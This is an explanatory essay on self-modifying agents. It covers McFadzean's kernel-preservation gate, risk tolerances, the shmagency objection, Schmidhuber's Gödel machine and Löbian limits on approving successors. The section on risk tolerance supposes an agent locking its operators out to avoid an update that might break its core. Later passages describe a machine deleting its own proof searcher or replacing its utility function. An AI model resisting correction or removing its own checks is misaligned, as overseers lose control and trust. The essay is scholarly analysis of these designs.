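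The definition of the core is also unsettled. The post *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification*, dated one day before the paper, gives it four parts: a continuous self, the ability to compare alternative futures as one's own, the ability to revise one's preferences, and the recognition of other agents as agents. The same change can be acceptable under one definition and not the other. For example, the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues might want to lock its present values permanently. The post calls this "preference freezing" and says it destroys the core. The paper's definition appears to allow it, since the agent would evaluate the change, its successor would carry out the decision, and its standards of interpretation would stay the same.

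No algorithm can decide for every modification whether it preserves the core, so McFadzean asks only for a sound gate, one that never accepts a destructive change but may reject harmless ones. The theorem covers a single choice and extends to a series only if every successor chooses by the same restricted rule. McFadzean therefore permits changes to the gate only if they keep it sound.

Even a perfect gate restricts only the changes an agent chooses. The paper distinguishes deliberative reachability, which covers the changes an agent can choose to make, from physical reachability, which covers everything that can happen to it, including a power surge or an intruder rewriting its memory. The theorem limits only deliberative reachability and leaves physical reachability to security engineering. According to the notes, greater capability expands physical reachability but not deliberative reachability.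 This can only be true of destructive changes, since a more capable agent will also think of more harmless changes it could choose.

The distinction also means that no evidence could count against the theorem. If an agent rewrites itself to remove its core, the gate must have accepted a change that it should have rejected, and the paper classifies that as a security breach rather than a choice. The theorem remains true, but designers can't use it to estimate how often such breaches will happen.

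### A penalty, minus infinity and no value

A designer could discourage the loss of the core by subtracting a finite penalty from the utility of any future in which the core is lost, by giving such futures a utility of minus infinity, or by leaving their utility undefined. Suppose an agent has three options. Option A is safe and worth 10. Option B is worth 100 and destroys the core. Option C is worth 12 and has a 0.1% chance of destroying the core. If the penalty is 1,000, C scores 12 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 11.

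| Option | Worth | Risk to the core | Penalty of 1,000 | Minus infinity | No value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | **10** | **10** |
| B | 100 | 100% | −900 | −∞ | none |
| C | 12 | 0.1% | **11** | −∞ | none |

The agent with the penalty chooses C, and the other two choose A. The agent that uses minus infinity rejects C because even a 0.1% chance of destroying the core makes C's expected value minus infinity. The agent with undefined values excludes C because one of C's possible successors has no core.

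Raising the penalty above 2,000 brings C's score below 10, so the agent chooses A instead. But an option with the same gain and a smaller risk would require a still larger penalty, and no finite penalty is large enough for every risk. The agent will also choose certain destruction if the payoff is large enough. With a penalty of 1,000, it chooses B over C if B is worth more than 1,011 before the penalty.

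A ceiling on utility makes the penalty more dependable. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, total utility can never exceed 10 if the discount factor is 0.9, so no gain could outweigh a penalty of 1,000. The agent would also never accept a risk of the penalty above 1%, because the expected penalty would be more than 10, the most it could gain. It would still accept a risk below 1% if the gain exceeded the expected penalty.

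Giving an option minus infinity and giving it no value rule out the same options here. The same holds for any partial evaluation in which at least one option has an ordinary value. Filling the gaps with minus infinity doesn't change which option is best, because minus infinity is below every number. In the simple version of McFadzean's model, where the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, "no change" always preserves the core, so at least one option always has an ordinary value. An agent that leaves destructive changes unevaluated therefore makes the same choices as one that ranks them last.

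McFadzean nevertheless rejects minus infinity. He considers it a category error to score the core's destruction at all, because that outcome removes the evaluator (*I.2 — Agency as Semantic Constraint*, notes on his follow-up paper of 15 December 2025). *Key Concepts*, a glossary of his framework, adds the practical benefit that an agent cannot optimise against its core if it cannot give the core's destruction any value, even a negative one. But minus infinity gives the same protection unless the payoff is infinite. In that case the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the designer ends up with an undefined evaluation anyway.

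### When no option is safe

Hardware faults happen even in an idle computer, so no option is perfectly safe. According to the notes on the follow-up paper, a rule that requires certainty cannot be physically implemented. If option A has a one-in-a-million risk, the two rules no longer behave the same way.

If A, B and C all score minus infinity, the agent is indifferent between a one-in-a-million risk of destroying its core and the certainty of doing so. If its tie-breaking rule picks B, it destroys its core without violating its preferences. If the values are undefined instead, Adm(s) is empty, so the agent has no options and what happens next depends on a default that its designers must supply.

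An undefined value is therefore safer than minus infinity if the default is safe. But a designer could add the same default to the minus-infinity rule, with an instruction such as "if the best score is minus infinity, halt", and the two agents would again behave identically. So the undefined value helps only because designers who use it have to think of a default.

The default is also hard to choose well. McFadzean's framework offers "authorised surrender", in which the agent stops acting, yields control and does not resist intervention. A chess program that does this loses one game, but a watering robot that halts with its valve open floods the greenhouse. If every option always carries some risk, an agent that requires certainty that an option is safe will fall back on its default at its first decision and never do anything else.

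Surrender is also hard to reconcile with the claim that an agent cannot evaluate the end of its own evaluation. According to the *Axionic Agency FAQ*, an agent can coherently choose to shut down. The notes on the follow-up paper instead describe surrender as a control mechanism outside the agent's evaluation. If so, the agent does not weigh whether to surrender, and its designers must specify the conditions that trigger surrender.

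### Tolerating a small risk

McFadzean's own solution is to tolerate some risk. The follow-up paper defines the kernel risk of an action a in state s as the probability that the core is gone afterwards:

r(a, s) = Pr[K = 0 after a in s].

An action is ε-admissible if r(a, s) ≤ ε(s), where ε(s) is a tolerance that the designers fix. (This ε limits a probability, unlike the ε of Tětek and colleagues.)

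The notes reject the rule of minimising risk first and using value only to break ties, because it leads to "bunker behavior". For example, if option A is worth 10 and has a risk of 1 in a million, while option D is worth 1 and has a risk of 0.9 in a million, an agent following this rule chooses D. It gives up nine-tenths of the value for a negligible reduction in risk.

In the follow-up paper, the agent therefore prefers the option with the higher value if both options' risks are within the tolerance, and the option with the lower risk if either exceeds it. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the agent compares A and C by value and chooses C, as the agent with the penalty of 1,000 did. With a tolerance of 0.05%, C is too risky and the agent chooses A.

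The tolerance and the penalty can still lead to different choices. Suppose C were worth only 10.5. The penalty would reduce its score to 9.5, and the agent would choose A. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1% would choose C, because it ignores any risk up to that limit, even when the gain is slight. Now suppose another option is worth 1,000 and has a risk of 0.2%. The agent with the penalty scores it at 998 and takes it, while the agent with the tolerance refuses it whatever it is worth.

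The two-part comparison also puts every option in a single ranking. Options within the tolerance come first, in order of value, and the rest follow in order of increasing risk. Option B, which is certain to destroy the core, comes last. An agent that follows the comparison therefore ranks even the actions beyond the tolerance, and chooses the least risky when nothing is within it, although the notes state elsewhere that such actions drop out of deliberation entirely. If they did drop out, the agent would again need a default whenever every option was too risky. The designers can rank the dangerous options last or add a default, but leaving the value undefined does not determine which.

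Ranking by risk alone may also give the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose its operators are about to install an update, and the agent estimates a 5% chance that the update will break its core. If every option now exceeds the tolerance, the agent looks for the one with the lowest risk, which may be to lock the operators out. The framework permits surrender but doesn't require it. According to the notes, the framework also neither requires nor forbids resistance to shutdown, and that question is left to rules built on top of the core.

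#### How small risks add up

A limit on each action does not limit the risk over the agent's lifetime. If the risks are independent, an agent that takes a 0.1% risk n times loses its core at least once with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is about 10% after 100 choices, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. An agent making one such choice a minute reaches 1,000 in less than 17 hours. Because the agent accepts any risk within the tolerance for the slightest gain, it may well take risks close to the limit repeatedly.

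To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 choices, the designers would need a tolerance of about 0.001% per choice. To keep it below 1% forever, they could set the tolerance at 0.5% for the first choice and halve it for each later one. But according to the notes, the tolerance has a physical floor, ε_min, that no amount of intelligence can remove. If every action carries at least that much risk, the chance that the core survives n actions is at most (1 − ε_min)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. An agent with a tolerance will therefore almost certainly lose its core if it acts for long enough, whereas under the original theorem it never chooses to destroy it.

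This need not be a problem if the floor is low. If the risk per action is one in a billion, the core has an even chance of surviving about 693 million actions. A tolerance far above the floor does much more harm, and physics does not require designers to choose one.

Setting the tolerance requires a value judgement. According to the notes, ε is not one because it represents hardware faults and other uncertainty that no one can remove, but that uncertainty determines only the lowest achievable risk. If the designers set the tolerance exactly at that minimum, the agent may act only in the least risky way possible, which brings back the bunker behaviour. If they set it higher, they decide how much extra risk to accept for a more useful agent. A finite penalty requires the same decision but makes the exchange rate between risk and usefulness explicit.

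All of this also depends on the agent's estimates of risk. An agent that compares thousands of options by value will tend to find attractive but dangerous ones that pass the risk limit only because it has underestimated their risk. The actual risk per choice may therefore exceed the tolerance, in which case the total risk adds up faster.

### Does agency itself rule out destroying the core?

In posts before the paper, McFadzean made the stronger claim that any agent keeps its kernel simply by being an agent. If that were true, designers would have much less to enforce. *The Reflective Stability Theorem*, dated 13 December 2025, states that an agent capable of coherent self-modification must preserve its kernel, because it cannot coherently choose to destroy it. The paper, dated the next day, proves only that an agent with the restricted rule will not choose to destroy its kernel. *Sequence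 12*, a summary from February 2026, still repeats the stronger version, saying that "the act of choosing requires the kernel".

The post argues that to evaluate a change to itself, an agent must represent the self that would result, connect its present preferences with that self, compare this future with others, and apply standards that it may later revise. In its view, each of these steps uses part of the kernel, so an agent that considers destroying its kernel is using the kernel to justify removing it. The post concludes that "the evaluative machinery annihilates itself mid-evaluation".

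But the machinery stays intact throughout the evaluation, and the agent loses it only after acting. Similarly, a judge can sign an order abolishing her own court, because she needs the court's authority only when she signs.

A realistic agent scores the future by its present function, so it can coherently score a future in which its kernel is gone. The realistic greenhouse robot could put a value on using high pressure even though it knew that the damage would stop it from watering. People do the same when they write a will. The objection that nobody is left for whom the future has a value would be a problem only for a hedonistic agent. An agent that leaves such futures unscored therefore does so because someone designed it that way.

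#### The shmagency objection

McFadzean's stronger claim resembles constitutivism, a family of views in moral philosophy on which some norms bind every agent because following them, or being subject to them, is part of being an agent. In two well-known versions, Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, and J. David Velleman holds that the aim of action is to make sense of oneself. Constitutivism is attractive because, if it is right, asking why an agent should accept these norms makes no more sense than asking why a chess player should try to checkmate the opponent.

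Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected that one can always ask for a reason to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever feature is supposed to make agents subject to the norm. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. The rules and aim of chess determine the player's best move, but the player ought to leave. The best move matters only to someone with a reason to play. Enoch argued that the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone with a reason to be an agent, and that those norms cannot supply the reason.

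The same question arises for an agent considering option B. Even if only systems with the core count as agents, as McFadzean claims, the agent can still ask whether it has a reason to remain an agent when it could get 100 by ceasing to be one, and a definition of "agent" does not provide that reason.

Constitutivists reply that agency is not like chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from every other activity in two ways. It has the largest jurisdiction, since anyone who plays chess, gives up chess or wonders whether to play is acting as an agent. It is also closed under reflection, because asking whether to be an agent already involves weighing reasons, which only agents do. A shmagent that seriously argues for its position is therefore an agent after all, and one that only recites the words of the objection, as a parrot could,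 poses no challenge.

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop calling agency inescapable, because people escape it whenever they fall asleep. On his view, an agent can sensibly ask whether to remain an agent, and the norms of agency answer that question. But it makes no sense to ask whether a being that is not an agent has reason to be one, because a being that cannot act on reasons cannot have reasons to do anything. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues more directly that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

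These are good replies to Enoch. The norms of agency could have authority over every agent even if a being outside agency had no reason to become an agent. But the replies don't support the claim that an agent cannot choose to destroy its core, because both Ferrero and Silverstein accept that agents can choose to stop being agents. Ferrero describes suicide and deliberately induced unconsciousness as ways of leaving agency by exercising it to the end. Silverstein compares agency to his office, which he can leave even though he must do something in it, such as standing up, to get out.

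Silverstein also thinks that the norms of agency often recommend ceasing to be an agent. A soldier may have excellent reasons to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and someone may do well to become unconscious so that they can't be blackmailed. If he is right, an agent with good judgement will sometimes choose to end its own agency, and a rule that prevents this will sometimes stop it from doing what it has most reason to do. *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* (Hanson, 2025) goes further and treats a kind of escapability as a hallmark of constitutive norms.

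Ferrero warns against confusing closure with stability under reflection. Closure means that an agent always judges its own agency by the standards of agency, but it does not guarantee that the judgement will be favourable. McFadzean's stronger claim requires that guarantee, and the replies to Enoch do not establish it.

Enoch's objection is a reason to doubt that a capable agent would follow the restricted rule unless it was designed to. The objection doesn't affect the theorem in the paper, which assumes that the agent follows the rule.

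Even if the constitutivists win the argument, designers still have to worry about the shmagent. For Ferrero, a being that does not reason poses no philosophical threat because it cannot raise an objection, but it can still affect the world. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* says that a system that destroys its core stops being a sovereign agent and becomes a "policy engine or optimization process". The post's examples include hard-coding a single policy. A chess program that did this could go on winning games for years. A program in charge of a power station could do the same and go on running the station, but it could no longer reconsider what it was doing.

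## What does a rule of "no change without proof" guarantee?

McFadzean's theorem assumes a gate that can identify harmless changes. One way to build such a gate is to require a proof with every change. Finding a proof may be hard or impossible, but checking a finished one is mechanical. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, used this idea to design the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite almost any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself.

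### How the machine works

The machine runs on a computer with a lifetime of T steps. Its initial software, p, has two parts that share the processor. One is a problem solver, which acts in the world and can be any existing learning algorithm, however poor. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of p.

A typical utility function for the machine is the reward it expects from the present step t until the end of its life:

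u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ],

where s is the state of the machine, including its software, Env is the state of the environment, and r(k) is the reward the machine receives at step k. Designers can substitute any other function that they can define formally, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

The designers also give the proof searcher a set of axioms, which cover:

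- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state from one step to the next;
- the rewards and costs, including the cost of computation;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it behaves;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory;
- the machine's initial state, including the text of p;
- the utility function.

It may seem circular for p to contain a full description of p, but a program can include instructions that print its own text.

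The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques. A technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording something that the machine has just observed in its own memory. A faulty inference therefore cannot enter the proof. The technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would rewrite p. The machine then tests whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has the form

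u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The variable switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0, and t₁ is a time in the near future. If the bit is set to 1, switchprog takes control at t₁; otherwise p continues. A target theorem states that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than not switching. If the machine proves such a theorem before t₁, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and runs switchprog. The machine has no other way to set the bit or start switchprog. The solver's ordinary actions in the world need no proof.

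### What the optimality theorem states

If the machine doesn't switch, p keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of any rewrite p might still find, and Schmidhuber's main result depends on this.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem (Theorem 4.1) assumes consistent axioms and applies to any utility function that designers can formalise. It states that whenever the machine runs a switchprog (a program that can rewrite the machine's own code) after proving the target theorem, starting that program has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

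The theorem holds for a real machine only if the axioms it uses are true of that machine and its surroundings. Consistency is not enough, because axioms that never lead to a contradiction can still lead to false conclusions if one of them is false.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense if switching to it now is better than continuing the current search, under the machine's axioms and in the time that is left. It need not be the best program that exists. Suppose a machine can prove that a certain rewrite would bring its total reward to 110, and that waiting for a better one would bring only 105 because the better one would arrive late. A third rewrite would bring 1,000, but the searcher will never find a proof for it. The machine adopts the first rewrite, which is globally optimal in this sense.

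Schmidhuber also describes a more permissive machine whose target theorem uses ≥ instead of >. It rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof that the first rewrite is useful already takes into account every later rewrite it leads to, including any disastrous ones, because the utility function covers the rest of the machine's life. Everitt and colleagues needed an induction over rounds to reach a similar conclusion. The Gödel machine doesn't need one, but each of its proofs has to cover much more. If the new software will also rewrite itself based on proofs, the machine has to show that those proofs are trustworthy, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can do so.

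### A restriction that depends on a preference

The Gödel machine combines the constraint approach with the preference approach. Its admissible set is

Adm(s) = { m in M : the machine has proved that E(s, m) > E(s, no change) },

where "no change" includes continuing to search. The proof requirement is a constraint, because it excludes every rewrite without a proof, including many that would in fact raise utility. The utility function decides what the machine has to prove. The machine also doesn't need to collect admissible rewrites and choose the best. It can take the first one it finds, since the proof has already compared that rewrite with waiting for others.

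The machine must prove that a rewrite has higher expected utility, not that it will succeed, so a rewrite that fails one time in ten can be admissible.

The proof requirement does not protect the machine's goal for its own sake, because the utility function determines what counts as useful. Suppose the chess program were a Gödel machine whose axioms implied that the opponent would keep the promise to resign. It could then prove that replacing its utility function raises its reward, and it would give up its goal.

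#### What the machine can and cannot rewrite

A rewrite can change how the machine divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs. It can make the solver run experiments to learn more about the environment, or add theorems to the axioms to shorten later proofs. It can also replace the utility function and the target theorem, if the machine proves that the new ones are better as judged by the old ones. A rewrite cannot change the clock, other parts of the machine's state that are reserved for the hardware, or the fixed rule by which the processor executes instructions. But the machine could still improve its hardware through its actions in the world. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends ten years building a faster computer.

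The proof searcher has no special protection either. If the machine earns the most reward by pressing a single lever as fast as possible forever, it may delete the searcher to save time. *2006* (2007), a review of 75 years of artificial intelligence, confirms that the optimality claim covers rewrites that destroy the searcher. The new software may then change itself without proving anything. The proof requirement is not reflectively stable, because a machine that has it may approve a successor that lacks it. If the axioms are true, each rewrite still preserves expected success by the utility function in force when the machine made it.

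### A faster subroutine

Suppose a machine has a billion steps left and gives half of them to its solver. The solver earns one point per task and takes 1,000 steps to complete each one, so the machine completes a task every 2,000 steps. A sorting subroutine uses 400 of the solver's 1,000 steps. The searcher finds a version that uses only 200, which would let the machine complete a task every 1,600 steps. Installing it would take 10,000 steps, during which the machine would do nothing else.

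Without the new subroutine, the machine would complete 500,000 tasks in the rest of its life, and with it about 625,000. But 500,000 is the wrong figure for the right-hand side of the target theorem, because it ignores what the searcher might find next. Installing the subroutine takes time in which the machine could have completed five tasks. The faster subroutine gains one extra task every 8,000 steps, so it needs 40,000 steps to make up for them. If the searcher were going to replace the whole solver after 20,000 steps, the new subroutine would have made up only 2.5 of the five tasks by then, and the target theorem would be false.

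The machine therefore has to prove four things:

- The new subroutine gives the same results as the old one on every input the solver will send it.
- It takes 200 steps instead of 400.
- Installing it takes no more than 10,000 steps and changes nothing else.
- The search will not soon produce a rewrite that makes the new subroutine a waste of time.

The fourth is awkward because it concerns the future results of the machine's own search. Schmidhuber is right that the machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. His example is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. Proving that this rewrite has higher utility may be easier, because a faster searcher also finds later rewrites sooner.

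#### What the search costs

The initial searcher gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), and shorter techniques get higher probabilities. In phase i of the search, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i × P(w) steps each. If a successful technique needs f steps to write its proof, the whole search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps.

Suppose techniques are built from ten possible instructions, so that one with n instructions has a probability of 10^(−n), and suppose the successful technique needs 1,000 steps. If it is four instructions long, the search takes on the order of 10 million steps, which is fewer than the billion this machine has left. If it is six instructions long, the search takes on the order of a billion steps, which would use up all that remain. If it is 20 instructions long, the search takes on the order of 10²³ steps, or about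 3 million years on a computer that executes a billion steps per second.

Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the fastest proof technique up to a constant factor, but that factor is 1/P(w), which can be very large. The machine can in principle reduce it by rewriting its searcher, though it first has to find a proof with the slow searcher. It can also reuse techniques that have worked before. Designers can help by adding useful theorems to the axioms in advance, but Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

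### Where the guarantee fails

#### False axioms

Suppose the designers of a greenhouse robot give it the axiom that high water pressure never damages its controller. The robot can then prove that it should always use high pressure, and it rewrites itself to do so. The proof is valid, but the axiom is false, and the high pressure breaks the controller.

The problem can get worse if the robot records the damage. Its observations enter its proofs as theorems, so it now has a theorem that contradicts an axiom. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including the target theorem for every possible rewrite. Once the searcher finds such a derivation, the proof requirement no longer blocks any rewrite.

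Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilistic axioms. If damage is improbable rather than impossible under the axioms, observing it need not contradict them. He thinks a probabilistic machine may be the most realistic kind, because all physical hardware makes errors. But such a machine has no certain theorems about itself, only statements that are true with some probability. Its designers have to decide what probability is high enough, much as designers using McFadzean's approach have to choose a tolerance for risk.

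#### Good rewrites without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. Limited time and memory also prevent the machine from finding many proofs that do exist. Without a proof, the machine keeps its current software, so the rule is sound if the axioms are true, but it isn't complete.

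Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often improve software without proving that the new version is better, because they can test it. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning systems similarly undid changes to themselves that had not been followed by faster reward. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on external benchmarks.

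Zhang and colleagues also claim that a class of programs that simulate and modify themselves is equivalent to the Gödel machine, and that the machine's optimality theorem applies to these programs. If they are right, the theorem still holds only under its original conditions, which a language model that revises itself after a benchmark test does not meet.

#### A badly chosen utility function

The proof requirement does not correct the utility function. A greenhouse robot whose function rewards it for watering cacti will look for provably better ways to water them. The rule also allows a rewrite that leads to wireheading if the machine can prove that the rewrite will raise its utility. A more powerful proof searcher makes this problem worse because it finds more ways to pursue the wrong goal.

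### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, led the work on turning the design into a running program. For this purpose, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) revised the target theorem so that it explicitly includes switchprog and compares "wait until time t, then run switchprog" with "carry on as usual".

The machine must judge a future state by its present utility function, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does. But it uses the future state's model of the environment, because it will have learned more by then.

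Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to search for a proof. The machine can write a candidate program and then try to show that switching to it is better, working on a copy of its own state until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms and check whether any is a target theorem. They argue that adding a searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because if the searcher takes half the processing time, a computer twice as fast would make up for the loss. This is true of speed, but they also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a "poor" program.

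A program that reasons about its own execution must be able to inspect itself while it runs. In 2011 the two researchers were building a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own programming language, that would allow this. Their 2012 chapter *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in the collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, continues the work and presents a functional self-reflective system.

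In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the virtual machine Sleight, which was working by October 2013. Sleight lets a program read and change its own code and the record of what it is currently executing. On an ordinary desktop computer, the program has about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. A program can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

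The Gödel machine meant to run on Sleight was still unfinished. Steunebrink was working on a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, which the machine would need to prove anything about itself. He did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that included the prover itself. He was also not too optimistic that researchers could start such a machine and leave it alone, and thought they might have to raise it more like a child, with regular tests and corrections. He named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle.

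## Can an agent approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does?

Löb's theorem, which Steunebrink named as a possible obstacle to the Gödel machine, becomes a problem when an agent that acts only on proofs considers building another agent like itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, generation after generation. The most straightforward design cannot do this, for a reason they called the Löbian obstacle. Several designs get around it, but each gives something up.

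### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic and some axioms about the agent's surroundings. Let G be the statement that the agent achieves its goal. The agent follows this rule:

do b only if T proves "if I do b, then G".

The full version also allows actions that T proves will change nothing important. Building a successor is an action like any other, so the agent needs a proof that building it leads to G.

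Suppose a greenhouse robot has the goal "the greenhouse does not flood". On Monday it considers building a faster robot, S, which will take over on Tuesday and follow the same rule with the same system T. S may turn on the sprinklers, open the main valve or do nothing, and doing nothing is harmless. By reading S's code, the robot can prove this about any action b:

1. If S does b, then T proves "if S does b, there is no flood".

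To approve S, it has to prove this instead:

2. If S does b, there is no flood.

Anyone who trusts T can go from the first statement to the second, because they accept that whatever T proves is true. The robot has to take the same step inside T. Let □X mean "T proves X", and let X be "if S does b, there is no flood". The robot needs T to prove □X → X for every action b that S might take.

### Löb's theorem

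The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can rarely prove such a thing:

if T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of X only if it can prove X anyway, in which case nobody needs the voucher.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X", or L ↔ (□L → X). Gödel's method for making statements refer to themselves guarantees that L exists. Suppose T proves □X → X. It can then prove each of these lines:

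1. L → (□L → X), from the definition of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □X), because T can reason about what follows from its own proofs, including the proof of line 1.
3. □L → □□L, because T can check a proof of L and so prove that one exists.
4. □L → □X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → X, from line 4 and the supposition □X → X.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
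8. X, from lines 5 and 7.

If X is "0 = 1", then □X → X means that T never proves that 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, a result known as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same problem applies to the greenhouse robot. Suppose T could prove □X → X for all of S's actions, including opening the main valve, which would flood the greenhouse. By Löb's theorem, T would also prove "if S opens the main valve, there is no flood". S could find that proof and open the valve without breaking its rule. If T could approve S on these grounds, the rule would no longer restrict S.

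The robot could avoid the problem by itself proving X for each action. If S chose between two actions based on which of three weather forecasts it received, the robot would need six proofs. But if S had 20 sensors, each on or off, the robot would have to consider over a million possible readings for each action. It would also have to do all of S's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

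Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to approve a successor, S, without knowing exactly what S will do. In a proof, the agent may make claims about "every action that S takes", but it may not work out those actions one by one. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect that it would try to win because they knew how it searched for moves.

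### Trusting a weaker system

Löb's theorem allows a formal system to include the assumption that whatever a weaker system proves is true. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves X, then X" for every statement X. T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because in T₃ it can infer "there is no flood" from "T₂ proves that there is no flood".

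That successor can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent can't trust any system as strong as its own, so the chain ends after three constructions. Starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ only delays the end. An agent that starts with T_ω, which combines the axioms of all the numbered systems, can't trust T_ω itself. It has to give its successor one of the numbered systems, and the chain then ends after finitely many steps. Starting at a higher infinity doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) is finite.

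The successors also become worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones by a fixed rule after every cut. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove the general fact, because it can prove that T₀ has a proof for each height, and it assumes that whatever T₀ proves is true. If a T₁ agent's plan depends on the general fact, its T₀ successor cannot justify continuing the plan.

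A similar loss of strength from one generation to the next appears when the successor has sensors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had to use the full strength of set theory to let an agent trust conclusions that its successor draws from readings the agent has not seen. The agent one generation earlier then needs set theory plus the assumption that set theory has a model, and each earlier generation needs a further assumption.

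#### Making each system trust the next

Trust also can't run in the other direction, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂ and so on without end, if all the systems have the same form. No system in this chain directly trusts itself, and none is the last, but T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a T₁ proof by raising every index by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it therefore trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

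Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a repair in which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent can check any particular n by calculation, and if ZF is consistent, every n passes, so each agent can approve its successor. But T₀ cannot prove that *every* n passes, so it can no longer raise all the indices in its proofs at once.

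The repaired systems are consistent and never run out, but they prove that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. T₀ proves that if every n passed the check, T₀ would trust itself and be inconsistent. It therefore proves that some n fails, which would mean that ZF contains a contradiction. An agent using T₀ would risk everything on a computer search eventually finding that contradiction.

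### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets every generation use the same system without adding a false belief. The system, T_κ, has a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, but its axioms do not specify which. For every statement X(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves X(κ), then X(κ − 1).

The system trusts its own proofs, but each time it does so it must lower κ by one in the conclusion.

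The greenhouse robot can use this by giving its goal a time limit. Its rule becomes "do b only if T_κ proves that, if I do b, there will be no flood for κ days". Suppose that building S takes all of Monday and causes no flood. From Tuesday, S acts only if T_κ proves there will be no flood for another κ days. If κ is above 0, the robot may conclude that there will be no flood for κ − 1 days from Tuesday. Adding Monday gives κ days, which is what the robot had to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The robot can therefore approve S, and S can approve its own successor by the same reasoning.

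This system is consistent. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the axioms require only that the statements T_κ proves be true of n, which they are. By induction, the axioms are true for every natural number κ. A designer can set κ to a million and conclude that the robots will prevent a flood for a million days.

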